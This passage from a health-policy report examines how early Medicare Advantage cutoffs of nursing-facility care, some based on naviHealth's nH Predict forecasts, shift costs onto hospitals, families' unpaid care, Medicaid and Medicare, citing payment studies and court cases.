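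Such savings may harm patients. Wu and Shen grouped hospitals by how much the 1997 law was predicted to cost them and followed their Medicare patients. According to Loudenback's *Medicare Payment Cuts Under the ACA May Come at a High Cost*, they concluded that payment cuts may lead to smaller improvements in mortality. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that mortality rose at for-profit hospitals when they had trouble borrowing, as during the 2008 crisis, but did not rise significantly at nonprofits. Patients with public insurance and those with high-risk diagnoses were among the worst affected. Nonprofits may protect patients by accepting lower profits, at least while their reserves last.

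Closures and mergers can raise private prices even if no hospital shifts costs in the usual sense. Between 2010 and 2016, hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients were more likely to close or be acquired, according to a study that Baker describes. The hospitals that remain face less competition and can charge more. The price increase could take years, and the hospital that charges more might not be the one that lost money.

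### Who would bear the cost of waiting days

None of these studies measured how hospitals respond when patients wait for an insurer's approval or a nursing bed, so the following is inference. In the 200-bed hospital described earlier, the seven additional beds taken up by waiting patients would cost about $1.4 million a year at the Massachusetts figure of $550 a day. If the hospital recovered 20 percent of that from private insurers, they would pay an extra $280,000. If a third of the hospital's roughly 12,400 annual admissions were private patients, the increase would be less than $70 per private admission. An increase that small would be almost impossible to find in data on private prices, and the hospital would still have to cover $1.1 million.

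The hospital could first ask the Medicare Advantage plan itself for more money. If the plan paid enough to cover the hospital's losses, they would not fall on third parties. But the hospital has little bargaining power, because if it leaves the plan's network, it must accept traditional Medicare's rate for the plan's members.

A hospital may have more leverage over the same insurer's employer plans. Healthcare Economist's *How does hospital participation in a Medicare Advantage preferred network impact commercial* (2025) describes two possibilities. The hospital might demand higher prices from the employer plans in return for accepting Medicare Advantage patients at Medicare's rate, or the insurer might use access to its Medicare Advantage network as leverage over the hospital. In the first case, employers would pay for delays in Medicare Advantage, which covers none of their current workers.

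Nationally ranked and main teaching hospitals are the most likely to pass the cost on to other payers, and workers would then bear much of it. *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used hospital mergers to study the effects of higher prices. It found that employers outside health care cut their payrolls by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of health spending, and employed fewer people.

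Waiting patients could also raise private prices by filling beds. A hospital with few free beds has less reason to offer insurers a discount in exchange for more patients. A Medicare payment cut, by contrast, gives a hospital a reason to seek private patients. The shortage of beds could raise prices even if the hospital were already charging the most profitable price. Contracts usually fix prices in advance, so a few busy weeks would probably have no effect.

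Most other hospitals would probably have to accept lower profits or cut costs. Hospitals that treat many poor patients are least able to do either. They have few private patients to charge, and they may soon have more uncompensated care to absorb. America's Essential Hospitals, which represents such hospitals, estimates that recent acts of Congress will add $466 billion to uncompensated care between 2025 and 2034, and that these hospitals, 6 percent of the total, will bear a quarter of it. The association has an interest in a high estimate. Taxpayers already cover part of these hospitals' losses through supplemental payments. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2026) found that these payments reduce the swings in hospital profits but don't eliminate them.

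How the hospital responds affects how to count the cost. If it recovers $280,000 from private insurers, that money is a transfer, and adding it to the $1.4 million would count part of the cost of the beds twice. If it instead closes a psychiatric emergency unit that costs $1.4 million a year to run, the resources saved offset those used by the waiting patients. Society's loss is then the health that the psychiatric patients lose, which could be worth much more or much less than $1.4 million and would not appear in the hospital's or the plan's records.

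## Unpaid care by families

A daughter who takes her mother home early can't bill anyone for the care she provides, whereas a hospital that loses money on a waiting patient can try to recover it from another payer. It is also hard to measure how much unpaid care results from patients going home early, because insurers don't record families' hours and families who take a patient home sooner may differ from those who don't. Two changes in how traditional Medicare pays for care, neither involving AI, get around the second problem because they cut paid care more in some places than in others for reasons that had little to do with the families living there.

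### The joint-replacement experiment

In 2016 Medicare changed how it paid for hip and knee replacements in 67 metropolitan areas. It chose the areas at random, with high-spending areas more likely to be picked. Hospitals there had target prices, with bonuses and repayments, much like those Medicare introduced for hip-fracture surgery in 2026. The 2016 targets covered 90 days after discharge instead of 30. Hospitals could stay below the target by sending fewer patients to a facility.

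Werner, Coe and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Post-Acute Care Payment Reform*, studied more than 2 million Medicare patients. They measured how care changed in the selected areas and subtracted the change elsewhere. The share of patients going to a nursing facility fell by 2 percentage points and the share going home with home health care rose by 3 points, according to Penn LDI, where two of the researchers are directors. Patients at home also received fewer visits.

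By the end of the home visits, the share of patients who still needed help with activities such as bathing and dressing had risen by 1 to 2 percentage points, as had the share who received it, relative increases of 9 to 15 percent. Because the paid visits had ended, Werner and colleagues conclude that relatives probably provided the help.

Part of the increase may reflect a change in which patients were at home. Some of the additional home health patients would previously have gone to a nursing facility, and they were probably frailer than the rest. Their relatives still took on work that paid staff used to do, but patients who would have gone home anyway may not have needed much more help than before.

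Earlier evaluations estimated that the experiment saved $500 to $800 per operation. Penn LDI notes that relatives' lost wages alone may be less than that saving, and the arithmetic supports this. If one or two more patients in every hundred need help, the saving is $25,000 to $80,000 for each additional patient who needs it. Few relatives would lose that much in wages while someone recovers from a knee replacement.

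But that comparison leaves out families who would have helped anyway and now do more. *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* (Markovitz, Simon and colleagues, 2024), the official evaluation, reports that 96 percent of respondents to a 2022 survey of the experiment's patients said a caregiver had helped them after they returned home. If the new payment rules added an average of 25 to 40 hours of care per family, that time, valued at $20 an hour, would be worth as much as the saving. Werner and colleagues' results would not include those hours if the patient could manage alone by the last home visit.

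The 2022 survey found no increase in the burden on families. Patients at participating and comparison hospitals needed similar amounts of help with dressing, bathing and using the toilet. An earlier survey of about 17,400 patients had found that those at participating hospitals depended slightly more on caregivers, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale for bathing.

The later survey doesn't rule out an increase in unpaid care, because it compared the two groups only once and had no answers from before 2016. Hospitals in the areas that had to stay in the experiment originally spent 16 percent more per patient than others, a gap that had closed by 2023, according to *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion* (Spitalnic, 2026). If their patients had once relied more on facilities and less on relatives, unpaid care could have risen to the same level as elsewhere. Respondents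 also answered an average of four months after leaving hospital, so they had to remember how much help they had needed.

Help at home has become more common after other kinds of hospital stay too. Bressman, Coe and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Receipt of Help at Home After Hospital Discharge*, used a national survey of people in traditional Medicare who went straight home from hospital. The share who received help with daily activities in the next three months rose from 38.1 percent in 2011 to 51.5 percent in 2017. Among people who had no help before their hospital stay, it rose from 9.3 to 31.8 percent.

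This trend is weaker evidence than the experiment. As fewer patients went to facilities, the group going home may have come to include people who needed more help. The survey also didn't record who provided the help. But the share receiving help also rose among patients without any Medicare home health visits, from 22.1 to 28.1 percent, so those visits can't account for all of the increase. Of the people who began receiving help after their hospital stay, 37 percent were still receiving it nine months later.

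### The 1997 cap on home health payments

Before 1997, Medicare reimbursed home health agencies for the cost of each visit, with no limit on the number of visits. Aides, who mostly help with personal care, made almost half of all visits in 1996, and for many people the benefit had become a form of long-term care. The same law that cut hospital payments in 1997 also limited the average amount an agency could collect per patient per year. An agency could still provide many visits to one patient if it provided fewer to others.

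Costa-Font, Orsini and Raut (2026), in *Caregiving Across Generations*, describe the formula:

cap = 0.75 × the agency's own cost per patient in 1994 + 0.25 × the average cost per patient in its region in 1994

Suppose two agencies each provided 80 visits per patient in 1994, and every visit cost the same. If the regional average was 60 visits for the first agency and 100 for the second, their caps were equivalent to 75 and 85 visits. Two similar patients could lose different amounts of care because of what agencies in neighboring states had charged three years earlier. Researchers can compare such patients to see what their families did.

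The cuts were large. The average number of visits per patient fell from 74 to 42 between 1996 and 1999, and visits by aides fell by 79 percent between 1996 and 2000.

*Effect of Medicare home health care payment on informal care* (Golberstein, Grabowski and Langa, 2009) found that older people with disabilities received more unpaid care where Medicare's cap on home health payments was stricter, but only if they had lower incomes. The researchers suggest that many higher-income families did without the lost care or paid for it themselves. They could not tell how many families did each, so the study does not show how much of the lost care was wasteful.

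Costa-Font and colleagues studied people over 65 who had difficulty with daily activities and at least one living child. The share who received help from a child rose by 1.36 percentage points, or 2.28 percent, for each visit by which the cap was tighter. Relative to past use, the cap was tighter by the equivalent of about 19 visits in Utah, the most restricted state, than in Kentucky, the least restricted, so the estimate implies a difference of 26 percentage points between them. Nationally, the share who received help from their children rose after the cap from 29 to 44 percent among married people and from 69 to 80 percent among unmarried people, although other trends may have contributed.

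Some families responded by living together. Orsini (2007), in *Essays on Informal and Formal Care for the Elderly*, found that where Medicare's payments became less generous, more older people shared a household.

Costa-Font and colleagues also report an effect on the next generation. They studied people who needed help between 2010 and 2018 and who had been under 65 with living parents when the cap was in force. These people were 25.1 percent more likely to receive help from their children or grandchildren for each visit by which the cap had been tighter where they lived in the late 1990s. The researchers attribute this to young people seeing relatives and neighbors care for the old and coming to regard it as normal.

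That estimate is too large to accept as stated. About 54 percent of the group received such help, so a 25.1 percent change is almost 14 percentage points per visit. This would imply a difference of more than 250 points between Kentucky and Utah, which is impossible. The calculation also adjusts for the state where people lived in 2010–2018, so it depends on those who had moved since the cap. Some older people move to be near their children, and children who live nearby are more able to help. The paper finds that people more exposed to the cap were more likely to have a child within ten miles. A lasting effect on families is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak.

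In 2020, Medicare changed home health payments again, reducing them for patients who had not just been in hospital. These patients account for half of all home health episodes, according to *A First Look at Shifts in Community-Entry Home Health* (2026). Comparing families before and after the change could show whether relatives still respond as they did in the 1990s.

### How far the results apply to a forecast

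A woman who can't get to the bathroom alone needs the same help whether she is home because of a hospital's bonus, a payment cap or an algorithm's forecast. If an insurer uses a forecast to end paid care while patients still need it, relatives will probably take over some of the work, as they did after 1997, but the amount could be very different.

In the official evaluation, 88 percent of joint replacements were elective. Patients who plan surgery can arrange weeks ahead for someone to stay with them, and hospitals in the experiment did more to prepare patients beforehand. Someone who shatters a shoulder cannot plan ahead, and her family may learn only days in advance that her coverage is ending. Families therefore probably do more work per patient after a forecast ends a stay than they did in the experiment.

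The financial incentives of the hospitals and naviHealth are more alike. Hospitals in the experiment were responsible for 90 days of spending, about as long as naviHealth manages a patient's care, and neither had to pay for a relative's time. *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* found that some hospitals also sent more of their Medicare Advantage patients home with home health care after the experiment began, although the experiment did not cover those patients.

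The 1997 cap is less comparable because it mostly affected people who needed help for months or years, while nH Predict forecasts the length of a short stay after hospital. Under the cap, agencies also decided which patients would lose visits, whereas a forecast sets an end date for a particular patient.

A forecast can also factor in a family's help. nH Predict uses the patient's living situation, so it may predict a shorter stay for someone who lives with a relative if such patients left the nursing facility sooner in the past. The relative's unpaid care would then be one reason the insurer expects to pay for fewer days, even if nobody has asked whether the relative can provide it.

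### What an hour of unpaid care is worth

Economists commonly value an hour of a relative's care by the wages the relative gives up. This method captures a real loss to the family, but it counts a retired husband's time as worth nothing and the time of a daughter with a low-paid job as worth little. As a result, the cheapest policy appears to be shifting care to the people who earn the least.

Replacement cost values family care at the price of hiring someone to do the same work. *What is the Marginal Benefit of Payment-Induced Family Care?* (Coe, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports that an aide for 44 hours a week cost almost $46,000 a year in 2016, or about $20 an hour. This method values every caregiver's time equally. It can overstate the cost if an aide would finish the work faster, or if the relative cooks and does laundry for the whole household during the same hours.

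A survey can also ask people what they would pay to avoid an hour of caregiving. *Preferences for Postacute Care at Home vs Facilities* (Geng, McGarry and colleagues, 2024) found that people who imagined themselves as caregivers valued the hour at $5.66, while those who imagined themselves as patients valued an hour of their caregiver's time at $1.53.

The method used to value unpaid care can determine whether an early discharge looks like a gain or a loss. When the widow's plan ended her nursing stay ten days early, society saved up to $3,233 after subtracting the cost of home health care, but not the value of her daughter's time.

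| How to value the daughter's time | Per hour | If she helps for 60 hours | If she helps for 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages, if she is retired | $0 | Gain of $3,230 | Gain of $3,230 |
| What caregivers would pay to avoid an hour | $5.66 | Gain of $2,890 | Gain of $1,540 |
| Lost wages, if she earns $30 an hour and misses work for half the time | $15 | Gain of $2,330 | Loss of $1,270 |
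| Price of an aide | $20 | Gain of $2,030 | Loss of $2,770 |

*Gain or loss to society from ending the widow's nursing stay ten days early, before any effects on health.*

Every method shows a gain at 60 hours of unpaid care, but only some do at 300 hours, or five hours a day for two months. The number of hours therefore matters at least as much as the price per hour, and neither payment study measured the hours.

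None of these hourly values includes the effects of caregiving on the relative's own health. Penn LDI's *Shifting the Burden* cites an estimate that unpaid care for older Americans is worth $522 billion a year, based on hours alone, and argues that this is too low. Caregivers are more likely to borrow money, retire early and have worse health. A fuller estimate would add these losses to the value of the hours, without counting the same lost wages twice. Some of the losses would occur even without caregiving, since families may ask a relative who is already in poor health or out of work to help.

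Unpaid care can also improve the patient's health. Coe and colleagues used a trial in three states that gave some Medicaid patients a cash allowance they could use to pay relatives. Patients whose families were involved in their care had fewer infections and bedsores and used less hospital care. But these families helped alongside paid aides, and many received money for it, so the trial provides little evidence about relatives who have to replace an aide without pay.

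Official decisions about Medicare's payment rules can leave out the cost of relatives' unpaid care. CMS (2026) will require most hospitals to join an expanded version of the joint-replacement program from January 2028. By law, Medicare's chief actuary first had to certify that the expansion would not increase Medicare's net spending, which Spitalnic did in August. That calculation doesn't include relatives' hours. The law also requires that quality not fall, but CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Model Generates Savings to Medicare* bases its quality finding on complications, deaths, readmissions and emergency visits, not on how much care relatives provide.

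### Patients who would rather be at home

Insurers and CMS can reply that many patients want to go home. CMS's *Faster, Safer Recovery at Home After Joint Replacement* (2024) says that patients in nursing facilities are often stuck in bed and face a higher risk of infection, and that many recover faster at home. In the 2022 survey, hip-fracture patients at participating hospitals were also more satisfied than those at other hospitals with where they went after discharge, by about 6 points out of 100.

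Geng and colleagues estimated the dollar value of this preference. They asked 1,555 people aged 45 or older to imagine recovering from a stroke or hip replacement, or caring for a 70-year-old relative recovering from either. Each person chose repeatedly between a nursing facility and home health care, with different costs, quality and hours of family help. On average, they would pay $51.81 a day more for care at home than for a shared room in a facility. A calculation that includes the daughter's hours should also include this benefit, which would add about $520 over the widow's ten days to the gain from sending her home.

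Patients and caregivers differ in how much family care they would accept before preferring a facility. Caregivers would pay $45.54 a day for the patient to be at home, but each daily hour of care they must provide lowers that by $5.66, so they prefer the facility once care takes more than about eight hours a day. Patients would pay $58.08, and each hour of a relative's care lowers that by only $1.53, so they would prefer home even if a relative had to provide care 24 hours a day. A patient's wish to go home is therefore poor evidence that the arrangement suits the caregiver. Caregivers with insecure jobs would pay less than half as much for care at home as those with secure jobs.

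These choices were about a hypothetical illness, and people may answer differently after a week of lifting someone out of bed. The respondents were also free to choose, while a patient whose coverage ends on day 17 may be glad to leave or may have no other affordable option. The insurer's records would show the same discharge date in either case.

### Patients with nobody at home

Studies of unpaid care can miss the people most affected by a cut in paid care. Costa-Font and colleagues included only people with a living child. If someone without family loses paid care, nobody's unpaid hours increase, but that person may fall, miss a dose of medicine or have to pay for an aide.

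*Functional Limitations, Medication Support, and Responses to Drug Costs among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports on a survey of Medicare Advantage members living at home. A quarter had difficulty with two or more daily activities, and only about one in five of these had help with their medicines from relatives, friends or other caregivers. Those without help were the most likely to skip medicines because of the cost. Some of them may have had relatives who would have helped after a hospital stay, so the survey can't show how many had nobody to help them.

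Married people can often rely on a spouse, which may be why fewer of them received help from their children before the 1997 cap. A widow without children has neither source of help, and women are more likely to be in this position because they tend to outlive their husbands. A daughter who lives far away or can't take time off may not be able to help either. A widow without help could hire an aide, but five hours a day would cost about $3,000 a month even at the 2016 price. If she can't afford that or manage alone, she may have to stay in the nursing facility, which she would pay for at first and Medicaid would pay for later.

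## What reaches state Medicaid programs

Frances Walter, the 85-year-old with the shattered shoulder, enrolled in Medicaid after her plan stopped paying for her nursing stay on day 17. The nH Predict algorithm had forecast a stay of 16.6 days. According to Ross and Herman, a naviHealth medical director cited that forecast two days before the denial in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later ruled in her favor and called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

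Her case shows that Medicaid can end up paying for a stay after a plan stops covering it, but Ross and Herman don't report how much Medicaid paid. By law Medicaid pays only after other insurers, so the state would have been entitled to recover money from the plan for any day that both had covered.

Dolores Millam's bill never reached Medicaid. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the 15 days were up, when staff still had to move her with a mechanical lift. She stayed until late October, and her bill came to almost $40,000. In November a judge decided it should be paid in full. If she had lost, she would have owed more than a third of the median older American's savings, which *Asset Spend-Down and Medicaid Enrollment in Nursing Homes*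 (Aboulafia, Chen and Grabowski, 2025) puts at $103,800.

### Paying until the savings run out

Suppose a plan stops paying too early and the resident stays in the same bed. Let *D* be the number of days the plan should have covered but did not, *L* the number of days she stays after it stops paying, and *S* the number of days her savings will last. Then

extra Medicaid days = the smaller of *D* and (*L* − *S*), or zero if *L* is less than *S*

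If the plan stops paying 21 days early and her savings last 180 days, the added cost to Medicaid depends on how long she stays. If she leaves or dies after 150 days, Medicaid pays nothing. If she leaves after 190 days, Medicaid pays for 10 extra days, and if she leaves after 300, it pays for all 21. A resident who is already on Medicaid has no savings to use up first, so Medicaid starts paying immediately.

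Most people who enter a nursing home without Medicaid do not go on to enroll in it. Aboulafia and colleagues followed 191,416 people in traditional Medicare who entered a nursing home in 2018 and stayed beyond any days that Medicare covered. Of those who were not on Medicaid at the start, 16.4 percent enrolled by the end of 2022. Among those still in a nursing home after four years, the share was 62 percent.

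These figures allow a rough estimate of how the cost is divided. Of the residents whose stays began with Medicare coverage, 39 percent were on Medicaid by the time that coverage ended. If a plan stops paying ten days early for 100 such residents and all of them stay, Medicaid immediately pays for 39 of them, or 390 days. If 16.4 percent of the other 61 later spend down their assets and qualify for Medicaid, it eventually pays for up to 100 more days. The residents or their heirs pay for the remaining 510 days.

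If Medicaid pays an assumed $250 a day on top of what residents contribute from their income, it spends up to $122,500. The federal government reimburses at least half of that, so the state pays at most about $61,000. A plan that had been paying $500 a day saves $500,000. Even if every patient stays in the facility, the state's share is therefore at most about an eighth of the plan's saving. Private savings cover more of the days than Medicaid does.

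The estimate could be too high or too low. Aboulafia and colleagues studied only traditional Medicare, and members of private plans may have less money saved. But people whose plan cuts them off early may also be more likely to recover and leave than people who stay on after traditional Medicare stops paying. The state's share would also vary with residents' wealth. At each point in their stays, Black residents were 10 to 17 percentage points more likely than white residents to have spent down, which the researchers attribute to existing differences in wealth.

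Residents who spent down their assets took about six months on average to enroll in Medicaid, and this delay makes the cost hard to trace. A state that receives an application in February has little reason to ask whether a plan should have paid for three more weeks of care the previous August.

### When a short stay becomes a long one

A change of payer can also affect how long someone stays in a nursing home. *Patient Versus Provider Incentives in Long Term Care* (Hackmann, Pohl and Ziebarth, 2018) examined about 551,000 nursing home stays in California, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania between 2000 and 2005. All the residents began by paying privately, and some later switched to Medicaid. The switch changed the incentives of both the resident and the nursing home.

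When a resident moved onto Medicaid, her monthly price fell by almost 90 percent, from about $5,100 to $789 in a typical case, because she owed most of her income instead of the full private rate. This gave her less financial reason to arrange a move home. The nursing home received 15 to 18 percent less per day than before, but still more than her care cost. It therefore gained by keeping her if it had empty beds, but if it was full, it gained by discharging her and admitting someone who paid the private rate.

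Residents and nursing homes both acted in line with these incentives. In nursing homes with many empty beds, people on Medicaid were 0.9 percentage points less likely to go home in a given week than people paying privately, a difference of about 30 percent. In nearly full homes, the gap was 0.4 points. Hackmann and colleagues also followed Californians as they switched from paying privately to Medicaid and found that, where beds were empty, their monthly chance of going home fell by 2.9 points. The residents' measured health did not change in a way that would explain the drop.

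This adds slightly to the cost of an early cutoff. If a plan's decision puts residents on Medicaid a month sooner, about three in every 100 would stay who would otherwise have gone home that month. If those three each stay another 20 weeks, roughly the average that the study's discharge rates imply, Medicaid pays for the extra month plus an average of about four more days per resident.

The same incentives can keep people off Medicaid. Someone with savings who loses coverage faces the full private price and has a strong reason to leave. A dual-eligible resident owes no more than the bulk of her income, so she can afford to stay. Early cutoffs should therefore send many people with savings home and leave states paying mainly for people already on Medicaid. This is an inference, since Hackmann and colleagues excluded stays that Medicare covered and people on Medicaid from the day they arrived.

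People in Medicare Advantage are more likely than those in traditional Medicare to return home after entering a skilled nursing facility. They should be less likely to if Medicare Advantage plans were turning large numbers of short stays into long ones. *Community Discharge After Skilled Nursing Facilities Between Medicare Fee-for-Service and Medicare Advantage* (Rivera-Hernandez, Chou and Kumar, 2024) looked at 2.4 million people who entered a skilled nursing facility in 2020. Within 100 days, 53.6 percent of Medicare Advantage members had gone home and stayed out of the facility for at least 30 days, compared with 42.7 percent of people in traditional Medicare.

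Those appear to be raw percentages from the first year of the pandemic, and plan members may have been healthier to begin with. But studies that accounted for such differences more carefully had similar results. Roy and colleagues found that plan members spent more days outside institutions, and *Medicare Advantage enrollment and outcomes of post-acute nursing home care* found the same for dual-eligible patients with dementia in counties where private plans had grown. Medicare Advantage as a whole is therefore unlikely to add many long-stay residents to Medicaid.

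Costs reach state budgets most directly through people who already live in nursing homes. *Trends and Variation of Medicare Advantage Among Long-Stay Nursing Home Residents* (Yun and Kosar, 2024) reports that 31.6 percent of long-stay residents had a Medicare Advantage plan in 2021, up from 13.0 percent in 2010. More than four-fifths of them were also on Medicaid. When a plan refuses to cover a skilled nursing stay for a resident who has both, Medicaid keeps paying for the bed. In June 2024, insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing stays from nursing home residents.

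Most of that cost is a transfer, because the resident occupies the same bed either way. The net loss is any recovery she misses without daily therapy. Some of the denials may have been right, since nursing homes have a financial reason to request skilled stays even for residents who would not benefit.

### Medicaid home care

When dual-eligible people go home early, the state can bear a different cost, because Medicaid often pays for the daily help with bathing and dressing that Medicare does not cover. If plans send people home before they can manage alone, Medicaid's spending on personal care should rise.

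The little evidence available does not show such a rise. *Medicaid Spending in Coordination-Only Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans* (Coulibaly, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,258 dual-eligible people in North Carolina who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan. About two-thirds joined a Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plan, a type of Medicare Advantage plan that must have a contract with the state Medicaid agency, and the rest joined ordinary Medicare Advantage plans. After the move, Medicaid spending on personal care fell for people in ordinary plans but did not change for those in Special Needs Plans.

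Lower spending does not mean people needed less help. The special plans had to follow a model of care that the state and CMS had approved, and their staff may have helped members keep services that other people lost. In that case, part of the state's saving on members of ordinary plans would be a cost shifted to their relatives.

Limits on Medicaid home care can have the same effect. Hackmann and colleagues note that states had long waiting lists for these services in the early 2000s and still do. If a woman leaves a nursing facility on day 17 and waits a year for an aide, the state pays nothing extra during that year, however much help she needs.

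Medicaid home care can also increase Medicare spending. Konetzka and Wang (2023), in *The Role of Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services*, found that dual-eligible hospital patients who had been receiving Medicaid home care were 5.2 percentage points more likely to use Medicare's post-acute care than patients with similar records who had not. A patient with an aide to help her bathe may be able to recover at home with visits from a Medicare nurse. The study could not rule out that the patients receiving home care were frailer.

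### Costs that return to Medicare

When members of a private Medicare plan switch to traditional Medicare, the federal government pays for their care directly. KFF's *Medicare Spending was 27% More for People who Disenrolled from Medicare Advantage* (2024) compared people who had a private plan in 2021 and traditional Medicare in 2022 with people who had traditional Medicare in both years. Medicare spent an average of $2,585 more per person on those who had left a plan, after adjustment for differences in health.

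The difference was much larger for people with full Medicaid benefits, at $9,435, or 61 percent. Skilled nursing care made up 62 percent of that difference, or about $5,850 per person, compared with about a third among everyone who left.

Some of these people may have been getting care that their plan had refused. Others may have left because they expected to need more care than their diagnoses would suggest. KFF adjusted for diagnoses and certain other characteristics but could not observe people's reasons for leaving. The Ohio retirees in Huckfeldt and colleagues' study lost their plan rather than choosing to leave it, yet they also received more intensive care afterward, which suggests that at least part of the difference KFF found comes from the coverage itself.

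An insurer can benefit twice when a costly member leaves its plan for traditional Medicare. It no longer pays for her care, and her spending can raise the county average that the government uses to set payments to private plans. A state can also save money if traditional Medicare covers a skilled nursing stay that the plan would have denied, because Medicaid does not have to pay for those days.

The share of long-stay nursing home residents who moved from a conventional Medicare Advantage plan to traditional Medicare each year fell from 22.0 percent in 2010–2011 to 11.6 percent in 2021–2022, according to *Disenrollment From Special Needs and Other Medicare Advantage Plans*. Over the same period, the share leaving traditional Medicare rose from 1.7 to 5.9 percent. Because fewer residents now leave private plans, more of the cost stays with Medicaid and families if those plans refuse care that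 traditional Medicare would cover.

Decisions in Medicaid can also affect Medicare's costs. In 2004, eight states paid private insurers a fixed sum per person to arrange nursing home and home care for people on Medicaid. By the end of 2025, 25 states did. *The Impacts of Medicaid's Managed Long-Term Services and Supports on Health Outcomes* (Lee, Rossin-Slater and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened when Florida and New York adopted this arrangement, county by county, between 2012 and 2015. It follows people eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid whose hospital and doctors' bills went to traditional Medicare, and compares them with similar people in California and Pennsylvania counties that had not adopted the arrangement.

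In Florida, the likelihood of a hospital stay rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 4.2 percent. Emergency admissions accounted for the increase. Flu vaccinations fell by 10 percent, and hospital stays for respiratory illness rose. New York had no significant change in hospital stays or vaccinations. Florida's insurers lost money if too many of their members were in nursing homes. The state did not pay them more for sicker members, whereas New York adjusted its payments for members' health. Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference in payment, or differences in how case managers worked, could explain the results. They found no change in nursing home use in either state.

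Total Medicare spending seems to have fallen even though hospital stays rose. *Managed Care in Medicaid's Long-Term Services and Supports* (Lee, Rossin-Slater and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the same research, estimated that Medicare spent 16 percent less per person in Florida and 5 percent less in New York. People saw doctors less often, had fewer tests and filled fewer prescriptions for painkillers, and those reductions outweighed the additional hospital bills. The spending estimate deserves less confidence than the hospital results because the 2026 version does not include it in the main text. The sample also left out anyone who died during the seven years around the change, and people near death are among the most expensive patients.

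An analyst who counted only hospital bills would therefore have concluded that Florida had pushed costs onto Medicare. Total spending alone would have shown a saving for both programs, but not that more people were going to hospital in an emergency.

### What a direct estimate would require

No published study appears to have estimated how much Medicaid spends because of Medicare Advantage denials. The North Carolina study comes closest, since it linked Medicare and Medicaid records for the same people. In the year after people joined a special plan, Medicaid's spending per person fell from about $7,100 to $5,100. For those who joined an ordinary plan, it fell from about $7,700 to $6,000.

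These reductions are weak evidence that private plans save states money. Coulibaly and colleagues compared the two types of plan with each other and had no comparison group that stayed in traditional Medicare. Most of Medicaid's spending on these people was its share of outpatient and doctors' bills that Medicare pays first, and that share can change without any change in care. The study also excluded nursing home residents and followed everyone else for at most a year. It would have missed a resident whose plan refuses to cover a skilled stay, and someone like Frances Walter, who was not on Medicaid when her coverage ended.

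A direct estimate would need four kinds of records for each patient: the plan's decisions and their dates, nursing home assessments, monthly Medicaid enrollment and Medicaid's payments. Researchers have already joined several of these. Aboulafia and colleagues matched assessments to monthly enrollment, and Konetzka and Wang combined Medicare and Medicaid claims with assessments from nursing homes and home health agencies nationwide. Nursing home assessments cover every resident of a certified home, whoever is paying, so they would show whether a patient stayed after the plan stopped paying.

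The main gap in the data is the plans' decisions, though CMS has begun to collect some of them. Medicaid's own records are also incomplete. Lee and colleagues report that the national data for 2011 to 2019 omit most records of long-term care that private Medicaid insurers arranged. In states where these records are missing, a researcher could see that a person had enrolled in Medicaid but not what her care cost.

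Even with complete records, comparing patients whose coverage ended early with everyone else would give the wrong answer. Plans presumably end coverage sooner for people who have recovered, and those people are less likely to need Medicaid. A better study would compare patients in similar condition, some whose cases went to stricter reviewers and some whose cases went to more lenient ones. Researchers would need to follow them for at least two years, because spending down takes six months on average and often much longer.

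### How states respond

When Medicaid has paid for a dual-eligible person's care that Medicare should have covered, the state can try to recover the money from Medicare. Connecticut, Massachusetts and New York did this for so many home health claims that CMS ran the Home Health Third-Party Liability Demonstration in the 2000s, which settled the claims by examining a sample instead of arguing over each one.

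That approach is harder to use against private plans. The state would have to find out that a plan had denied care, obtain the medical records and dispute the decision with that insurer. If a patient spent down to Medicaid eligibility months after the denial, the state would also have to investigate a period before she was on Medicaid. A state would recover most easily on denials for long-stay residents, because it is already paying for their care on the day the plan refuses.

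A state can also arrange for one insurer to receive both Medicare and Medicaid payments, so that a plan that ends a nursing stay still has to pay for the care that follows. In 2023, 46 states had contracts with Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans, according to Coulibaly and colleagues, but 37 of them used contracts that require a plan only to coordinate care. Those plans don't pay Medicaid's costs, so they save money by ending a nursing stay, just as ordinary plans do. Only a quarter of dual-eligible people could join a plan that fully combined the two payments. Studies in Massachusetts and Tennessee have found less nursing home use among people in more closely integrated plans, though the people who choose such plans may differ from those who don't.

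Some states might save more by changing how they pay nursing homes. Hackmann and colleagues simulated a policy in which Medicaid moves 10 percent of its daily payments into a lump sum at the start of a stay, so that a nursing home gains less from each additional day. Medicaid stays became 17 percent shorter and spending fell by 8.4 percent. They also simulated charging residents the full daily price and giving them a voucher to compensate. This shortened stays by 20 percent but raised Medicaid's spending by 5.5 percent. The simulations did not include the cost to relatives who would look after people at home, or any harm to residents who left too soon.

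States under financial pressure can also cut their own benefits, and at least two have used algorithms to do so. Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that the system violated participants' right to due process. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, wrote in 2017 that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records as unreliable before building the formula from the rest.

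In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a person on Medicaid should receive. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and assigned each group a number of hours. The algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). The software also contained mistakes, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of many people with the condition. A state court struck the system down in 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

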